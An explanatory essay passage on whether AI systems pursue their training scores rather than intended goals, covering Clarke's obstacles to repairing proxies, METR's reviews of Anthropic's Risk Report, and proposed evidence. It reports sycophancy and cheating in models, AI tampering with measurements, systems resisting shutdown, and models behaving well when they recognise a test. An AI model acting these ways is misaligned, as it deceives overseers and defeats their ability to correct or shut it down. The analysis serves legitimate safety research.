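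More evidence is now available, but it is mixed. Developers have seen sycophancy and cheating in widely used models, but they have also fixed some of these problems quickly. For example, OpenAI began to withdraw a sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days.

Another objection is that Christiano has picked one limitation of machine learning out of many. AI systems have also struggled where data are scarce or where they need to understand cause and effect, so it isn't obvious why the difficulty of measurement deserves special attention. The best reply is that progress in AI should gradually remove the other limitations, but a system that learns from less data or reasons better about causes won't automatically pursue what we want rather than what we measure.

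More capable AI could also help fix these problems. It could find flaws in a score before training begins, or explain a complicated plan to the person who must approve it. People could use fairly well-behaved AI to build better-behaved AI.

Exploits accumulate when a system finds them faster than its developers can fix them. Suppose a system finds 10 exploits a month and its developers can fix up to 12. If a more capable system finds 100 a month and helps the developers fix up to 60, then 40 a month accumulate, but if they can fix 120, they still keep up. Nobody has measured these rates for real systems, and developers can only fix the exploits they know about.

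Christiano thinks automated checking may have the same problem as the systems it checks. If developers choose AI checkers for looking reliable, the checkers will learn to look reliable, whether or not they are. This isn't inevitable, since checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. But adding AI checkers doesn't solve the problem by itself.

### Why people might not repair a proxy

To repair a proxy, people have to notice that it has failed, want to fix it, and still be able to. Clarke describes five obstacles to different parts of this process.

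People may not notice that anything is wrong, or may doubt it, because most of the numbers look good. If they do notice, competition may discourage them from acting. For example, a police chief who gives up a biased prediction program could see reported crime rise and lose the job. Powerful people who benefit from the proxy may also lobby to keep it. Finally, society may depend on the AI systems too much to switch them off, or the systems may resist shutdown.

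Clarke compares this to the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British made people better off at first. By the time the British turned to confiscation and war, the Māori had already lost much of their control over the future.

In a comment on Clarke's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that dependence and resistance matter most. This seems right for judging whether a mistake would be permanent, because competition and lobbying can delay a repair for decades, but people can still change their minds.

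Clarke and Shah disagree about how easily people would catch an AI that tampers with measurements. Clarke pointed out that police officers who manipulated crime figures in New York's CompStat system eventually got caught, partly because people can understand how a human institution works, whereas machine-learning systems are harder to interpret. Shah replied that researchers can inspect a neural network more closely than a human brain, so replacing individual people with AI needn't make cheating harder to detect. Another commenter objected that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor chose a front-page story than why Facebook's algorithm picked a post, because we can question the editor and ask other editors what they think.

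### Why METR judged the current risk to be low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a detailed case that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that people don't want. Anthropic argues that the models probably can't do much harm in secret, that severe hidden problems with their goals are very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

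Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and they put less trust in Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

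The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

A model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe whatever it pursues, so this reassurance doesn't depend on rejecting any of the five premises. But it no longer applies once models become capable enough to cause one. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its analysis that capabilities and dispositions could change suddenly with scale. To stay as confident about more capable models, developers would need better evidence about what those models pursue, or safeguards that work even if the models resist them.

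There may not be much time to get this evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data, examined the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If AI speeds up AI research, the next models will arrive sooner, and developers will have less time to find and repair flawed training scores unless AI speeds up that work too.

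The low risk today doesn't support either side of the wider argument, because people who expect future AI to be dangerous and those who expect it to be safe can both accept that a system with limited capabilities is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

### Which premises matter most

The argument depends most on what models learn to pursue and on whether people can keep repairing the gap between the proxy and the intended goal. Hardly anyone disputes that training scores are proxies. The historical cases make the worry more plausible, but the CoinRun results would still be good reason to worry if we rejected every story about Facebook. The claim about repair is the most uncertain of the five because it is a forecast about whether repairs will keep pace with failures, which nobody has measured.

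The table gives an observation that would count against each premise.

| Premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Growth caused the known failures | The same proxies did just as much harm to each user when the systems were small |
| The causes are general | In most new uses, pushing harder on a proxy keeps improving the goal |
| Training scores are proxies | After heavy optimisation, high-scoring answers still look best to people who have seen the results years later |
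| Models pursue the score or something near it | In unfamiliar situations, models reliably finish the user's task even when a different action would score higher |
| Exploitation will outpace repair | Developers find and fix a growing share of exploits as models improve, including ones that testers have hidden |

Developers could start collecting the evidence about repair now. An independent team could plant flaws in training scores without telling the people who check them, then record how many flaws the checkers find and how long it takes. Repeating this with each new generation of models would show whether the checkers were keeping up.

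Evidence about what models pursue is less reliable. A model that recognises that it is being tested could finish the user's task to gain trust, as the con man does when he hands over five dollars. Researchers would therefore also need to look at the model's internal workings or test it in situations that it can't distinguish from ordinary use.
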